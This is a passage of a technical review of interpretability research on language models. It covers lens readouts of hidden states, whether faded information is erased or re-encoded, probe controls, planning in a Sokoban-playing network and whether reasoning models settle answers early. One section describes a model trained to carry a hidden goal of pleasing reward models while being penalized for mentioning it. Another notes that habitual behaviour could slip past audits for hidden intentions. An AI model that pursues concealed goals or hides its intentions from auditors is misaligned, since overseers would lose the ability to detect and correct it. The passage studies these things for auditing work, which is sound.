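When the words all came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole category appeared in the readout within the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. After "shark" alone, the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "submarine". The model was evidently representing the category rather than remembering 80 separate items, and the lens can express a category only as a collection of individual words. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of consciousness that gives the paper its title, likewise suggest in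 their part of the commentary that the 25 directions are better understood as a single "state of mind" than as dozens of separate contents.

When colour words followed eight animal words, a single colour word was enough for colours to dominate the readout. The researchers then used lists of four 20-word blocks, each from a different category. Every category stayed present throughout its block and disappeared within a few words of the next one starting. Individual words also remained visible long after the model had read them, provided the category didn't change. So old content seems to disappear because new content arrives, rather than because a certain number of tokens have passed.

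Part of this displacement could come from the way the researchers counted. If many colour words rise at once, they can push "whale" off a layer's top-25 list even if its own score hasn't changed. The experiment shows that animals become less prominent, but not how much of their representation remains.

A word that drops out of the current hidden state remains available, because attention can still retrieve it from earlier positions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expect the contents of the model's hidden states to change more abruptly from token to token than human thoughts do from moment to moment.

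### Holding a concept in mind while copying text

In the list experiments, the text determined what the model represented. In another test, the researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the hidden states at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly".

In a range of middle layers, the top word in the readout was "orange", and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. Words such as "imagine" and "thinking", which describe the task rather than the fruit, appeared in other middle layers. In the last layers at the same position, the readout switched to "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

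The same method works for a calculation. When the model had to evaluate $3^2 - 2$ while copying the sentence, the readout at "ook" went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" in successively later layers, before switching to "edly". None of the calculation appeared in the copied text.

The concept almost never appeared without an instruction. But mentioning it in the prompt was nearly as effective as asking the model to concentrate on it, at least for categories like fruit and for arithmetic. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant made it appear much less often than just mentioning it did, so the model has some control. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference. Nanda and his students had moderate success reproducing these effects in Qwen 3.6 27B.

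This is weaker evidence of a persistent encoding than it might seem. The researchers counted a fruit or arithmetic trial as successful if the concept ranked first at any position in any layer, so one brief appearance was enough. In their example of asking the model to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals together, both appeared at "ook", but neither appeared at the next word, "on". The instruction remains in the text, so the model could retrieve a concept from it now and then instead of holding that concept continuously.

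Two concepts can share a position more easily than a concept and a calculation can. When one of two concepts was among the top ten words, the other was there too 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if they didn't affect each other. For a concept and the answer to a calculation, the figure was only 9%, compared with an expected 29%. The second task also lowered the rate at which the answer appeared near the top anywhere in the copied sentence from 95% to 72%. So a concept may be missing from one position because the model is doing a calculation there.

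### What the lens leaves out

The J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can't directly represent concepts that take several tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and "photosynthesis" only as the fragment "phot". The lens also gives an unstructured list, so when "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, it doesn't show how the model relates them.

J-lens directions account for only a small part of a hidden state, at most 10% of the variance in the model's middle layers. They can still be important, because the lens ranks directions by their effects. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proves that a direction the lens selects can therefore explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance.

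In an experiment with 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate result without the lens, by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied it. They split it into a part made up of J-lens directions, which held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of cases, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but prevented it from altering the relevant J-lens directions in later layers, the success rate fell to 6%.

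However, only some tasks depend on these directions. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states of the question that followed. When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, so a word can be visible through the lens even when the model isn't using that representation for the task.

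Other information appears only when the task requires the model to report it or reason with it. The character count, for example, is missing from the J-lens readout in the line-breaking task, but numbers appear at many positions when the researchers ask for the count. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changes the model's answer from 46 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues call computations that don't need the J-lens directions *automatic*, but they cannot predict which computations will be automatic. They also warn that a frequently practised behaviour could become automatic and stop appearing in the readout, which limits the audits for hidden intentions that they describe in the same paper.

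The average Jacobian finds no readable concepts in the first third of the network, and this is the hardest limit to interpret. The model may not yet have formed concepts that it could put into words, or it may have formed them in a way that the average Jacobian can't translate because so many layers separate them from the output. The experiment with blended countries shows that the computation changes about a third of the way through, but it doesn't rule out such concepts in earlier layers.

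*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a later collection of lenses for open-weight models, includes a variant called the R-lens, which computes gradients differently. According to the documentation, the R-lens gives cleaner readouts in early layers. If those readouts reflect what the model uses, the original method misses at least some intermediate results in those layers.

The most negative result so far comes from GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, found that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. The J-lens ranked the answer below 11,000th in the first of these layers and in the top ten only in the last. Fitting the lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

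The comparison is partly unfair because the J-lens isn't meant to predict the next token, and it also does this worse than the logit lens in Sonnet 4.5. But the post reports that the J-lens also did worse on a task where, according to the theory behind it, it should do better. Gurnee and colleagues studied only large models and leave open whether smaller ones organize intermediate results in the same way, so the failure could be due to either GPT-2 or the lens.

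## Has faded information been erased, or only changed form?

When a word disappears from a readout partway through the layers, later layers may have subtracted it, other content may have become larger than it, or it may now lie along a direction that the readout doesn't measure. A better readout can recover a word that has changed form, but not one that later layers have subtracted.

In the strictest sense, almost no information is erased. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts have zero probability of giving exactly the same final hidden state at the last token, provided the weights start out random and training takes a finite number of steps. They also found no matches in billions of comparisons on six models. Their algorithm rebuilds a prompt from the hidden states at one layer by trying tokens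 at each position in turn until one reproduces the observed state.

The state at the top of the column after "She felt a sudden sense of fright," therefore still determines the whole line, including the sound that the next line has to match. But later layers can't run the kind of search needed to recover the line, and so far even researchers can recover a prompt from a single state only in principle. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which uses the last layer's states at all positions, likewise treats the problem as one of computation rather than missing information. The practical question is whether a later layer or a simple probe can still read the information.

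### Removal by later layers

Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components cancel earlier outputs. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, confirmed this in GELU-4L, a small transformer with four layers and eight attention heads in each. They measured how much of a component's output $b$ remains in the residual stream $a$ with the projection ratio:

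$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if the stream still contains the full vector and 0 if nothing is left along that direction. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the attention step of the third. Six of the third layer's heads wrote in the opposite direction and together cancelled about 91% of the vector. To check whether these heads were responding to the vector, the researchers subtracted it from the input that the heads copy from, and the ratio then stayed at 0.91.

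This is strong evidence of removal, but it comes from one head in one small model, and the removed vector may not have contained much information. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top", and appeared to do so just as much when the researchers gave it unrelated text. At least along the direction that favours "bottom" over "top", the head's output is nearly the same whatever the text, so cancelling it loses little information.

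For larger models, the evidence is less direct. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compares what each layer of Llama-3.1-70B adds to the residual stream with what the stream already contains. A negative cosine similarity between the two suggests that the layer cancels some of the existing content, and a positive one suggests that the layer strengthens it. After a short early stretch of strengthening, the layers in the rest of the first half mostly cancel existing content. Around the middle, they switch abruptly to strengthening it.

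The measurements come from ten maths problems. Csordás and colleagues warn that the method can miss new features that a layer writes while cancelling old ones, and that it may not suit hidden states in which many features have overlapping directions. The method also compares each layer's output with the whole stream, so it can't show which content the layer cancels.

A network can work without a vector once another component has used it. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that in small transformers trained to sort, deleting the first attention step's output right after the next MLP reads it does no harm, because the MLP's output contains everything in the deleted vector that matters for the decision. A readout that tracks the deleted vector would no longer detect this information, even though the network still has it in the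 MLP's output.

A possible output can also fade because the network has ruled it out. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a transformer trained on Sudoku-like puzzles and finds attention heads that lower a digit's score throughout a column that already contains it. Such heads could remove a digit from the readout after it has appeared for a few layers.

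### Dilution

A signal can also fade without any layer removing it. In most language models, each layer rescales the residual stream before processing it. If a vector stays the same while the rest of the stream grows, that vector makes up a smaller share of the next layer's input.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives an argument for why the stream grows. If $L$ layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared length of their sum is $L$, so the length grows roughly as $\sqrt{L}$. One layer's vector would then be a quarter as long as the stream after 16 layers, and an eighth as long after 64. Csordás and colleagues measured rapid growth in Llama-3.1-70B. They note that later layers could compensate by producing larger outputs, but that most training methods discourage the large weights this would require.

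In an example with invented numbers, a layer writes a rhyme as a vector of length 3 into a stream of length 10, which then grows by 5% per layer.

| Layers since the rhyme was written | Length of the stream | Length of the rhyme vector relative to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10.0 | 30% |
| **10** | 16.3 | 18% |
| **20** | 26.5 | 11% |
| **30** | 43.2 | 7% |

After 30 layers, the rhyme vector contributes less than a quarter as much as before to any readout that rescales the hidden state, including the logit lens. Other words may then outrank the rhyme word, which could partly explain why colour words displace animal words in the J-lens readout. Yet the projection ratio would stay close to 1, because the whole vector is still there.

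A probe that reads along the right direction could also still detect the rhyme. The 30 layers have added about 42 units of length. If that content points in random directions and a hidden state has 5,120 numbers, only about $42/\sqrt{5120} \approx 0.6$ units lie along the direction of the rhyme, compared with 3 for the rhyme itself. Real layers don't add content in random directions, so the interference could be much greater. But dilution alone would have to be much stronger than this estimate to hide a signal from a probe trained at the later layer.

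Dilution is probably uneven across layers. In Llama-3.1-70B, the size of each layer's output relative to the residual stream is fairly steady in the first half, drops sharply around the middle and rises again in the last few layers. We therefore expect a vector from an early layer to lose its share of the stream fastest in the first half and in the last few layers.

Some newer designs change how layer outputs are combined. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), Moonshot's 93-layer Kimi K3 replaces the plain sum with a learned weighting of earlier outputs, so a late layer can give an early contribution more weight again. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that Kimi's developers call the problem dilution. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) proposes a different solution, in which the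 length of the residual stream vector doesn't affect what a layer computes.

### Re-encoding

A well-known case of "erasure" may be a change of form. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the token at a position and its neighbours. For most tokens, the probes could still do this in later layers. But at the last token of a name or of a word that spans several tokens, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply within the early layers.

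Llama-2-7B splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", which mean little on their own. Feucht and colleagues suggest that early layers combine these pieces into a representation of the whole word and overwrite the pieces in the process.

The probes were trained on general text, so the drop shows that these hidden states no longer encode tokens in the usual way, but the information may still be there. A hidden state that represents *Star Wars* as a unit still implies the tokens "Star" and "Wars", and a probe trained only on names might recover them. Feucht and colleagues checked that an imbalance in the training data doesn't explain the drop, but this doesn't rule out a different encoding.

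The drop is also an unreliable sign of such units. When the researchers used the drop to search Wikipedia articles for these units, about 45% of the sequences they found with Llama-2-7B were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% with Llama-3-8B.

Other studies measure changes of form more directly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the more layers separate two hidden states, the less similar their statistics are. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that the directions for concepts rotate from layer to layer in every model examined, about five times as fast per layer in GPT-2 as in the much deeper Gemma-2-9B.

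The rotation can stop partway through the network. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) studies a direction that predicts which options a model prefers. The direction in layers 2 to 17 is nearly perpendicular to the one in layers 29 to 59, and probes trained in one range work poorly in the other. But from about layer 26 onwards, a probe trained at any layer works well at the other layers in that range.

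Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found a similar pattern by writing vectors into a 12-layer model. A vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the output, while one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths. Oskin attributes the early loss to the bottom two layers, which move the input token away from its direction in the vocabulary. Most of the layers above carry a vector in its original form.

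Oskin also found that three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the hidden state it received. If so, much of the re-encoding is predictable, and a linear probe trained at the later layer should still be able to decode the information.

A readout that ignores re-encoding can miss a connection between components. Oskin tested whether components in the middle of the network pass content to later ones. Scoring the middle components' output with vocabulary directions and the later components' input with the directions of the later components' own layer gave a correlation of −0.02. Using the later layer's directions for both gave 0.28.

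### The same question through three lenses

Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens to correct the logit lens for re-encoding. It adds a learned translation for each layer:

$$\mathrm{tuned}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ are trained to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible, which gives sensible predictions in models where the logit lens fails. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, for instance, the logit lens shows nothing readable before layer 21. In more than half the layers of OPT-125M, the logit lens's top word is often the input token.

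But a lens trained to match the final prediction isn't trained to show the steps that lead to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the three lenses on a question that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" after working out that the question is about Mars.

| Lens | What it applies before the output step | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| **Logit lens** | Nothing | Fragments below depth 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
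| **Tuned lens** | A map trained to match the final prediction | "red" from depth 38 onwards |
| **J-lens** | The average effect on present and later outputs | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

The tuned lens tends to show the final answer early. Intermediate results sometimes appear in its list, but they rank below predictions of the output.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate results. The J-lens recovered these results best on every set, though sometimes only slightly better than the logit lens. The tuned lens did worst overall and recovered almost nothing on couplets. At the line break it predicts whitespace, which is a reasonable guess for the next token but gives no information about the rhyme.

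In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from the vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. The lens can therefore produce plausible words in these layers while barely using the hidden state.

The paper that introduced the J-lens includes this comparison, on prompts designed to have a hidden intermediate step. When the task is to predict the next token, the tuned lens does best instead. But the model seems to rely more on the J-lens directions. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate result changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses.

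If "Mars" disappears from a readout, the explanation depends on the lens. With the tuned lens, the answer may have become predictable. With the logit lens, "Mars" may lie along a different direction. The J-lens corrects only for the average change of direction.

### Controls for probes

A probe trained separately at each layer can still detect information when the direction that encodes it changes between layers. But the probe may also learn to solve the task itself, so a drop in its accuracy may not mean that the network has lost the information.

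Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older, non-transformer language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. For example, "cat" might always be labeled a preposition. A probe can do well on this task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

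A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random control labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech.

Measuring selectivity instead of accuracy can make information that seemed to fade appear to grow stronger. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% in ELMo's first layer to 96.6% in its second, while its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which would help a probe that memorizes.

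The same could happen in a couplet. Suppose researchers assigned each rhyme word, such as "fright", a random but fixed ending, then tried to predict that ending from each layer. If accuracy on the random endings declined across layers along with accuracy on the real ones, the fading signal might be the identity of "fright" rather than a rhyme the model has prepared.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the original control task as unnatural. The task treats a word like "love" as always a noun or always a verb, and the best way to solve it is pure memorization.

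In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than these controls. This kind of control would be useful for studying fading across positions, where a probe might also learn the position instead of the plan.

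### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a probe can read a rhyme from the newline at layer 30, but the same probe finds nothing there at layer 50. Four tests can narrow down the cause:

1. **Train a new probe at layer 50, with a control task.** If it works, the information is still there, and dilution or re-encoding is likely. If it fails, later layers may have removed the information or put it in a form that a linear probe can't read.
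2. **Transfer the layer-30 probe to layer 50, after rescaling the hidden state.** If the rhyme has only been diluted, the old probe should still tell rhymes apart, though with smaller differences between their scores. If the rhyme has been re-encoded, the old probe should fail while the new one works.
3. **Patch the newline at layer 50 with the hidden state from a couplet that has a different rhyme.** If the new rhyme appears, the model still uses what is stored there.
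4. **Patch earlier positions, especially "fright", at several layers.** If this changes the rhyme while patching the newline doesn't, the model gets the rhyme from the earlier position.

In the second test, a probe can fail to transfer even if the direction representing the rhyme has hardly changed. Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens usually works well at neighbouring layers, and less well the more the statistics of the hidden states differ. In Pythia-12B, a few unusually large values in the hidden states account for much of that difference, and values like these can stop a probe from transferring.

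Two failed probes are not enough to establish that a network has removed information. The strongest evidence would come from identifying the component responsible, preventing it from reading the signal, and checking that the signal then survives, as Janiak and colleagues did. If researchers know the original vector, they can also use the projection ratio, which should fall if the network removes the signal but stay close to 1 if the signal is only diluted. A fall doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the network may have copied it into another form before removing the original.

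A patch can fail even when the information is still present, because later layers may have already used it. Csordás and colleagues replaced individual hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B with an uninformative average. On an arithmetic problem, replacements in the first half of the network affected the answer, but those in the second half had almost no effect. In the 70-billion-parameter model, skipping a layer in the second half at earlier positions also had little effect on later tokens, except for some layers near the top. A signal that fades in the upper layers of an earlier position may therefore be one the model no longer uses.

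The fourth test can also give a weaker result because the text has grown longer. This fading occurs across positions rather than layers, as each earlier token tends to receive a smaller share of attention when new tokens arrive. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, appended the same text to pairs of different prompts and measured how much the hidden states still differed after $t$ tokens. Beyond the first layers, the difference in trained models shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7. At $\alpha = 0.6$, it would fall by about 92% between the 16th and the 1,024th token.

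The table gives the results expected when each route occurs alone, although several can occur together. "Faded spot" means the layer and position where the original readout stops detecting the future output.

| Route | New probe at the faded spot | Old probe at the faded spot | Patch at the faded spot | Patch at earlier layers or positions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Removal** | Fails | Fails | No effect | Works if the model used the signal before removing it | Output of a first-layer head in GELU-4L |
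| **Dilution** | Works | Works, with weaker scores | Works if later layers still read it | Works | The invented rhyme in a growing stream |
| **Re-encoding** | Works | Fails | Works if later layers still read it | Works | Preference direction in early and late layers |
| **Handoff** | May work | May work | No effect | Works at the same position in lower layers | Rhyme word to newline in Gemma-3-27B |
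| **Late lookup** | Fails | Fails | No effect | Works at the word that holds the information | Rhymes in Qwen3-14B |
| **Override** | Works | May work | May shift the probabilities without changing the choice | May restore the original choice | Forgotten puzzles in Leela |

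## What keeps a plan or goal represented for longer?

Most of the future outputs described so far are readable in only a few layers or at a few positions. Networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban keep their plans for much longer. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a probe that predicts at least 90% of one network's box pushes 50 moves in advance.

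In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is recurrent, so it starts each move with the hidden states from the end of the previous one. Each of its three layers has a hidden state for every square, and the network updates every state three times per move. It learned from rewards alone, with no built-in simulator or search program.

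### Reading and changing a Sokoban plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network represents, for each square, the direction (if any) from which the player will next step onto it and the direction (if any) in which the player will next push a box off it. A linear probe using only the square's own hidden state predicts both far better than a probe using the board. Adding the neighbouring squares' hidden states hardly helps. The network therefore stores each step of the plan at the square where it will happen, much as Leela represents a future rook move at h4.

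Drawn as arrows, the decoded steps form connected routes. These grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several routes often grow at once. The network replaces routes that turn out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five moves at the start of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra updates. Over these updates, the decoded plans predicted its later moves more accurately.

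To test whether the network follows its plan, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route, then steered the network toward the long one by adding the probe's vectors to its hidden states. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and one for an arrow at the start of the long route. The network then moved the player along the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% with random vectors. It pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% with random vectors. But the researchers added the "never" vector again at every move, so the result doesn't show that the network would have kept the inserted plan by itself.

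A plan in a Sokoban-playing network seems to last only while it fits the rest of what the network represents. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a bad plan on the network and then stopped, it usually worked out a better one and followed that instead. They suggest that the hidden states at other squares still contradicted the inserted plan.

The plan also takes time to form. The network sometimes moves in a circle before touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. Its plans are less accurate than usual when a circle begins, and they improve about 60% faster during the circle than at comparable moments. Forcing the network to make six idle moves at the start of each level eliminated about three quarters of the early circles.

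### How the plan gets from one move to the next

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without a probe. The hidden states at each square have 96 channels across the three layers, and 59 of these, which they call *path channels*, directly represent future movement. One, for example, is high at squares from which a box will move right.

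Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous move and letting the network recompute them from a single view of the board lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. So the network depends on carrying its plan over and can't simply rebuild it at each move.

A ConvLSTM has an obvious place to keep a plan. Each hidden state consists of a memory cell $c$ and an output $h$, which the network updates as follows:

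$$c_n = f_n \odot c_{n-1} + i_n \odot j_n$$

$$h_n = o_n \odot \tanh(c_n)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate $f_n$ controls how much of the old memory cell remains. The network computes $i_n$, $j_n$ and $o_n$ from the board, the neighbouring layer and its previous output, $h_{n-1}$.

The network depends less on its memory cell than on its hidden state $h$. Replacing the cell's old value with an average at the start of every move lowered performance by 21%, while replacing $h$ left the network unable to solve any levels. Replacing the forget gate with an average lowered performance by less than 3%. The plan therefore persists mainly because the network rewrites it at each update, based on the previous version.

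The weights that rewrite the plan also extend it. If a path channel for "right" is active at one square, these weights activate it at the next square along. Separate weights extend routes backward from the targets, and others make turns. If a route runs into a wall, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases its last steps. When two routes compete, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other.

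The strength of these weights limits the length of the route the network can maintain. The original network, trained on 10 × 10 boards, failed on a zigzag level of 16 × 16 squares. When the researchers multiplied the weights by 1.2, it solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. This is good evidence that the rewriting sustains the plan.

A lasting plan also has to change as the network carries it out. After each move, the player or box is in a new place on the board. Weights that detect these objects then add a signal of the opposite sign to the path channels, which deletes the completed step from the plan.

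When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the later push in a long-term channel. A short-term channel represents the earlier push and blocks other directions at that square. Once the first box has moved, this blocking ends and the later push appears in a short-term channel too.

### What a transformer can do instead

A language model has no comparable state that it overwrites at each step. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that only the text persists from one generated token to the next. The model does store the hidden states of earlier positions, but it could recompute them from the text.

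A transformer can keep a plan available by recomputing it at each position, attending to an earlier position that contains it, or writing it in its output. Only writing it in the output lets the lower layers use a result from the upper layers.

None of these methods requires the plan to be present in every new column. But the Sokoban network overwrites its hidden states and can't access earlier ones, so if it doesn't carry a plan forward, it has to recompute one from the board.

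Recomputing a representation is enough to maintain it when the context keeps evoking it. In the word lists, for example, a category such as animals stayed represented as long as the list continued with animals. A standing goal could persist in the same way.

### A goal tied to the assistant's role

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. Its training data included fictional research about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. According to this research, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, for instance, and to poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of the biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also began to act on biases it had not been trained to act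 on, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

One feature represents these biases. It was active in all 100 short prompts that used the labels "Human" and "Assistant", but in only one of the same prompts without the labels, a request for a poem. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the labelled prompts and at most 3% of the others. The researchers trained the transcoder without any such dialogues, so it hadn't simply learned to associate the feature with the labels.

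These counts are per prompt, and the prompts stop where the reply would begin, so the counts don't show that the features stay active at every token of a long conversation. However, attribution graphs for words well into a reply also contain these features, which get most of their input from features for the dialogue format. Every conversation has that format, so the model can activate the goal again whenever it is relevant and doesn't have to carry it from one token to the next.

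Suppressing the features lowered the probability that the model added a verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, the model told the user to call 911 in 42% of samples and to vote in 56% when the features were left alone. With the features suppressed, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.

The model's bias toward chocolate was a partial exception. When the researchers asked for the best soup ingredient, the model said "Chocolate", and steering against the bias features changed this to "vegetables". But most of the support for "Chocolate" came from ordinary cooking features. The model had practised this bias in training and had apparently also learned it as a habit, which can persist in the weights without any active representation of the goal behind it.

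The goal features contribute to different outputs depending on which other features they combine with. In a conversation about law, they combine with law features to produce advice about emergencies, and after a poem, they combine with poetry features to produce another verse. The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, represent a possible ending for one particular line.

| | Planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sokoban plan | Goal of pleasing reward models |
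|---|---|---|---|
| **What it specifies** | A word | A series of moves | A tendency that affects many outputs |
| **What keeps it available** | Attention to the newline | Rewriting at every update | The dialogue format |
| **When it loses its use** | At the end of the line | Step by step, as the network moves | Outside the assistant's role |

This is a single model with an artificial goal, learned partly from documents that describe the goal explicitly. A goal that emerged without such documents might have less clear features, or might depend on a narrower cue than the dialogue format.

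### Do reasoning models settle on an answer early?

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so an answer could form early and last for thousands of tokens. To test this, researchers often cut the chain of thought short and make the model answer immediately, a method called forced answering. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment as the first point at which the model prefers its eventual answer by a sufficient margin and doesn't change its preference later. A probe may be able to predict the answer well before then.

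*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with forced answering in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On fairly easy multiple-choice questions, both methods predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, long before another language model could infer it from the chain of thought. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. On graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started near chance and rose gradually.

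*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a similar difference in smaller, instruction-tuned models. Just before the chain of thought began, probes could predict the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On logic problems, where the chain of thought was generally most useful, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Models seem to encode an answer early mainly when they can work it out without writing down the steps.

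The successful probes in *Reasoning Theater* combine the hidden states of all positions so far, while ordinary linear probes that read a single position performed near chance. The answer may therefore be readable at only a few positions, which later ones can attend to, rather than at every token. Forcing the model to answer partway through its reasoning doesn't show whether the answer is present throughout, because a model that can answer an easy question immediately could do so at any point without having kept the answer.

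Decisions about whether to use a tool also become harder to read for part of the reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict these decisions in two open-weight models with an AUC above 0.9 before the first reasoning token. About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the AUC dropped, but it returned almost to 1 by the end. They trained a separate probe for each stage, so a simple change in the direction that encodes the decision can't explain the drop.

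The model may have become less certain for a while, or the tokens in the middle of its reasoning may contain little about the decision. The early and late predictions agreed more than 80% of the time, which fits either explanation. The end of the prompt seems to be an important position, much as the newline is when a model writes verse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) likewise finds that a signal for whether a model will refuse a request spikes at the end of the prompt.

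One kind of information can also fade while another becomes easier to read. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines a model that reasons about whether to intervene. Through most of the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision little better than a text-only baseline, but its AUC rose sharply to 0.976 at the end. The type of intervention was most readable before the reasoning began and then gradually faded. The model seems to identify the problem first and decide whether to intervene later.

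Individual hidden states rarely contain enough information to produce the correct answer. In the patching experiments of *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, an average of 17% of the chain-of-thought states from Llama-3.1-8B and 28% of those from Qwen2.5-7B recovered it. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) found that patching succeeded less often with states from each later quarter of the chain of thought.

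### An early answer can still change

A model's answer can be readable from the start and still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with dots, models changed their answers no more than 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But on a task about spotting anachronisms, a misleading chain of thought changed more than half the answers in every model, even though probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly. The early encoding evidently didn't prevent the models from following the text.

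Steering shows that models can respond to the encoded decision. At the strongest setting, Esakkiraja and colleagues reversed between 11% and 79% of tool decisions, depending on the model, dataset and direction of the change. In one case, steering led a model that had no way to play a song to set the volume to 100 instead. But they steered throughout the prompt and the reasoning, so the results don't show that the early encoding would have determined the decision on its own. When Cox and colleagues steered a reasoning model at every generated token, it had little effect.

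*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that removing the direction for the answer token changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases. The effect was largest in the late layers, just before the model turns its hidden state into a word, so it is weak evidence of how long the model had represented the answer.

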